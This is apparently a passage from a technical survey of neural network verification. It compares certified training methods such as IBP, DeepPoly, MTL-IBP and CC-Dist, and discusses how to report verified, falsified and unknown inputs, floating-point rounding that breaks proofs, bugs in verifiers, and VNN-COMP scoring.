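Jovanović and colleagues tested how jumps in the bounds affect training by widening IBP's intervals before every ReLU. Adding 2 on each side gave a verified accuracy of 73.4% on MNIST. They then let the added amount jump between 0 and 2 as the weights changed, which made the intervals tighter than always adding 2. Verified accuracy rose to 78.3% when there were few jumps but fell to 11.3%, close to guessing, when there were very many. They also modified existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but fixing one property often harmed another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

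### Smoothing the loss

If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should help the tighter relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens sharp local optima. They verified all the networks with the same complete verifier. Verified accuracies for a small convolutional network were:

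| Task | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

When both were trained with smoothing, DeepPoly beat IBP on all four tasks, as the explanation predicts. But at the two larger radii, smoothed DeepPoly was still worse than ordinary IBP training, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it was slightly worse than DeepPoly without smoothing. These shortfalls are partly due to the smoothing method, which estimates gradients from only 256 random samples and so trains slowly. Balauca and colleagues add that the paradox may also have other causes.

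A faster version averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's verified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, above MTL-IBP's 53.81%. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly beat plain IBP, which reached 45.36% on this network. DeepPoly training still needs too much computation for the larger seven-layer networks that give the best results.

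Kaulen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the radius. When they tuned the mixture of CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds for CIFAR-10, the best setting at 2/255 kept more of the tighter CROWN-IBP bound until the end of training, while the best setting at 8/255 ended with almost pure IBP.

### The price in standard accuracy

The next table gives standard accuracy followed by verified accuracy, in per cent, for a seven-layer convolutional network. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The rows marked 2024 come from *CTBENCH*. The retuned rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list two settings for each earlier method; the table shows the one with the higher verified accuracy. CC-Dist is De Palma's method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), and its figures are averages over six training runs.

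| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2024 | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| PGD, 2024 | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP, 2024 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| IBP, retuned 2026 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
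| SABR, retuned 2026 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |

CC-Dist's standard accuracy is lower than that of ordinary training by about 4 points on TinyImageNet, 10 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 36 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gap can be very small on easier tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, one method in *CTBENCH* reached 99.16% standard and 98.52% verified accuracy, compared with 99.50% standard accuracy for ordinary training.

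The zeros for PGD training are rough estimates because they come from only ten images per task. De Palma checked 500 images per task on similar networks and verified 1.2% and 0% on CIFAR-10, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

The retuned results are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the test images, as researchers had in earlier papers. When they used separate validation images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse.

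At 8/255, the PGD and MTL-IBP networks from 2024 withstood attacks on almost the same share of images, 35.93% and 36.02%. For the PGD network, the verifier returned "unknown" on nearly all of these images. For the MTL-IBP network, it proved 35.41% of all images safe and returned "unknown" on only 0.61%. Certified training removed almost all the unknown verdicts, but standard accuracy was 24 points lower. Most of the gap between the MTL-IBP network's standard and verified accuracy comes from images that are unsafe.

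### Relaxations, optimisation or the task

Researchers disagree about what keeps certified networks from being more accurate. Some attribute it to the relaxations, because training for tight intervals restricts the weights. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that at small radii the methods with the lowest propagation tightness had the highest verified accuracy. At large radii there was no clear pattern. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at a radius of 8/255, since networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant do better at that radius.

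Another view is that the difficulty lies in optimisation. By the earlier theorem, networks with nearly exact intervals exist for any continuous function, though they may be enormous. Better training has also improved standard and verified accuracy together without a tighter relaxation. De Palma first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples, then trains a second network with a certified loss and a penalty for differing from the teacher's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but verified accuracy did not change significantly.

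Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues verified 32.04% of images in 2018, and the best figure in the table is 35.41%. Kaulen and colleagues found that all the methods they tuned, including plain IBP, gave similar results at this radius.

The task itself may also be hard. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. All six failed on 452 images, whereas almost none would be expected if the networks failed independently. This suggests that some images are intrinsically difficult. However, all six training methods use IBP, so the networks may share a weakness that comes from it. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, datasets and verifiers, so a quirk of one network design is a less likely explanation, but IBP training could still be a common cause.

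Adversarial training gives a comparison without this restriction. De Palma's teacher network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has the same architecture as CC-Dist and a standard accuracy of 78.16%, but it withstands attacks on only 41.62% of images. Even a perfect verifier could prove at most that share safe, less than 7 points above the share proven safe for CC-Dist.

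## Reporting verified, falsified and unknown inputs

Suppose a neural network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images, and a team runs a verifier on the other 950. The verifier proves 700 safe, finds counterexamples for 120 and returns "unknown" for 130.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that are safe and that the network classifies correctly. The 700 verified images count towards it, and the 50 misclassified and 120 falsified ones do not. Robust accuracy is 70% if none of the 130 unknown images is safe and 83% if all of them are. The lower figure is the verified accuracy and the upper one is the accuracy under attack. The team can report this range for these images, but not the exact robust accuracy.

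More computing time can only narrow this range, because new proofs raise the lower limit and new counterexamples reduce the upper limit, each by 0.1 points.

### Percentages that are easy to confuse

If the team leaves out the unknowns, it gets 700 safe images out of 820 decided ones, or 85%. This is higher than the 83% the network could reach at best, because the calculation also leaves out the 50 misclassified images.

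The certified rate can also mislead, because it counts every input whose predicted class provably stays the same, even if that class is wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports it separately from verified accuracy. One network in the paper's experiments, a particle physics classifier, has a standard accuracy of 71.9% and a verified accuracy of 62.7%, but a certified rate of 82.9%.

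The range from 70% to 83% also applies only to these 1,000 images. If the team drew them at random from a larger collection, sampling error widens the range to about 67% to 85% at 95% confidence.

### What else to state

| Item | Why the figures depend on it |
|---|---|
| Input region and ε | A smaller region has fewer possible counterexamples |
| Choice of test inputs | Some benchmarks leave out images that are easy to verify or to attack |
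| Time limit and hardware | A longer limit or a faster machine decides more cases |
| Attack settings | More steps and restarts can lower the upper limit |
| Tool version and settings | A newer version may prove more inputs, or fix a bug that produced false proofs |
| Arithmetic | A proof for exact numbers may not hold for the deployed network |

If a report gives enough detail, readers can calculate figures it leaves out. Ladner and colleagues give a standard accuracy of 83.54% for the earlier CIFAR-10 network. α,β-CROWN verified 66.04% of images on that network and left 6.58% undecided. Subtracting both from the accuracy leaves 10.92%, which must be images that the network classifies correctly but for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample.

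### Two ways to misread "unknown"

Suppose the team will deploy its network only if robust accuracy is at least 80%. If the team counts unknown images as unsafe, it calculates 70% and rejects a network that may meet the requirement. It might then retrain the network to make it easier to verify, and lose standard accuracy unnecessarily. When comparing two networks, the team might choose the one that is easier to verify even if the other is more robust.

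If the team treats unknown images as safe, it gets 83% and deploys a network that may not meet the requirement. The network meets it only if at least 100 of the 130 unknown images are safe. The team can stop checking as soon as a verifier proves 100 of them safe or an attack falsifies 31. If the requirement were 65% or 85%, the unknown images would not affect the decision.

Failed attacks can be unreliable evidence that an unknown input is safe. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks missed, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. On two networks that they examined more closely, these points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, although ε was 0.2 or 0.5, so an attack has to land in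 a very small region to find them.

These networks are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary unknown inputs are unsafe. The share of unsafe inputs among the decided cases is also an unreliable estimate, because unknown inputs are not a random sample. An input whose true minimum margin is close to zero is hard both to prove safe and to attack, so it is more likely to be unknown.

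A deployed system can still send every unproved input to a person or a backup. This is sensible if errors have serious consequences, and for safe inputs it only adds a delay. Aviation developers need more than failed attacks as evidence of safety. Collins Aerospace, which proposed one of the competition's benchmarks, says that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance verification methods to gain approval from certification authorities.

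### When a proof over real numbers fails

Most proofs in this field assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about 16.

This can make a safe input unsafe. Suppose a programmer changes the small classifier so that it computes its constant score y0 as

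(16,777,216 + 2.5) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic the score is still 2.5, and both margins have a minimum of 0.5. But above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), the 32-bit format can represent only every second whole number, so the sum rounds to 16,777,218 and the score becomes 2. Both minimum margins drop to 0, and the input is no longer safe. With 64-bit numbers the score is 2.5 again.

Jia and Rinard (2020) warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding in either the verifier or the network can invalidate the verifier's guarantees, and noted that papers on verification rarely discussed the problem. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several other leading verifiers still assume exact arithmetic.

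Murray tested how much this matters, using a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and bounds how fast the margins can change as the input moves. On three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii, but there were false certificates for other inputs at radii of about two millionths or less.

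The result was different when Murray altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, as in the example above. The altered MNIST network lost only 0.07 points of accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, the search found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates. Rounding is therefore a small risk for an ordinary network, but a serious one if an untrusted party supplies the weights.

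### Outward rounding

A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. For example, if the exact lower limit is 0.1, which has no exact binary form, the verifier stores the nearest floating-point number below it.

For the altered classifier, a 32-bit verifier with outward rounding bounds the sum between 16,777,218 and 16,777,220, and therefore y0 between 2 and 4. The range for y0 contains both the exact score, 2.5, and the 32-bit score, 2. The best possible lower bound on the margin against class 1 falls from 0.5 to 0, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

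Outward rounding does not always cover the deployed network, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In the 32-bit format,

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 2

16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

if the computer works from left to right. In the first line every step is exact, so outward rounding has nothing to widen and the computed range is just 2. A computer that uses the second order gets 0, which is outside that range.

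Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of operations as the network, but not in general. The order of operations can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain formats or orders of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested caught every case.

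### How much looseness rounding adds

Murray measured how allowing for rounding in the network's own arithmetic affects verification results. Allowing for 64-bit rounding changed no verdicts for DeepPoly or Murray's method. The next table gives verified accuracy, in per cent, with exact arithmetic and with an allowance for 32-bit rounding. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

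| Dataset | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, 32-bit | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

DeepPoly loses more because it adds an allowance for rounding to every product, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray's method instead bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the region, then subtracts that amount once from the margin. It tightens this bound using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network.

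Rounding reduces the share of images DeepPoly verifies by more than the table shows, because these figures allow for only part of the 32-bit rounding. The version that its developers released for 32-bit networks verified at most 0.02% of images on every dataset except MNIST. The two methods also used different input regions (DeepPoly's boxes lie inside Murray's Euclidean balls), so each is best compared with its own result for exact arithmetic.

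Rounding also adds unknowns. On the CIFAR-10 network, Murray's method certified 46.1% of the images with exact arithmetic, and attacks showed at least 33.4% to be unsafe, which left 20.5% undecided. Allowing for 32-bit rounding lowered the certified rate to 33.0% and raised the undecided share to about a third.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier with a sound method can still give false proofs if its code has a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice because when only one tool proves a property and nobody finds a counterexample, the proof may be a real advance or the result of a bug. *SoundnessBench* helps detect these bugs by including instances with planted counterexamples, for which any "verified" verdict is wrong.

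When Zhou and colleagues ran four established verifiers on these networks, versions of three returned false proofs. These all involved average pooling, tanh or transformers, and none occurred on the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which most verifiers support best.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug in average pooling because both use the auto_LiRPA library. The library computed bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when it did not. Tools that share a library can therefore return the same wrong result. The developers have fixed this bug.

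The cause of the false proofs from the third verifier, Marabou, is less clear. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure on vision transformers. Marabou passed the problem to a commercial solver, which could report that there were no counterexamples when there should have been some.

### How the competition scores answers

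VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for each correct "verified" or "falsified" answer, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

Competition organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered "falsified" has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the property on one machine might not violate it on another.

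They therefore published two sets of results, one counting only exact violations as counterexamples and one allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, which changed 433 "verified" answers from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, a tool that samples the input region and can answer "verified" when it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. α,β-CROWN's results did not change.

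A tolerance changes the property, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both answers count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required each counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region and ran every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but the organisers could not use its counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

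In the regular track that year, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA gave one such answer each, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. The organisers also include problems with known answers. One benchmark contains networks built from 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, with a construction inspired by the *Reluplex* hardness proof.

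### Proofs that others can check

Anyone can check a "falsified" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but a "verified" verdict usually comes without a proof that users can check. They have to trust the whole verifier, including its libraries and solvers.

A verifier could instead save its proof to a file. For the small classifier's margin against class 1, the file could list the three final cases of the neuron splits, with the line used for each ReLU and the resulting linear bound. A separate checker would confirm that the cases cover the square, that each upper line lies above its ReLU, and that every bound has a positive minimum. The checker would not have to search for slopes or splits, so it could be much simpler than the verifier, and it could use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The file grows with the number of cases, so proofs of hard properties may be very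 large.

Some verifiers produce checkable proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method for doing this works with only one verifier. Another approach is to verify the verifier itself, as Tobler and colleagues did. Their certifier was slow because it used exact fractions, and preparing it for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray reduced this to 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit numbers and tracking the rounding error. A computer has checked the theory behind Murray's method, but not the Python program that applies it.

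VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "verified" answers. Its organisers listed this as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.
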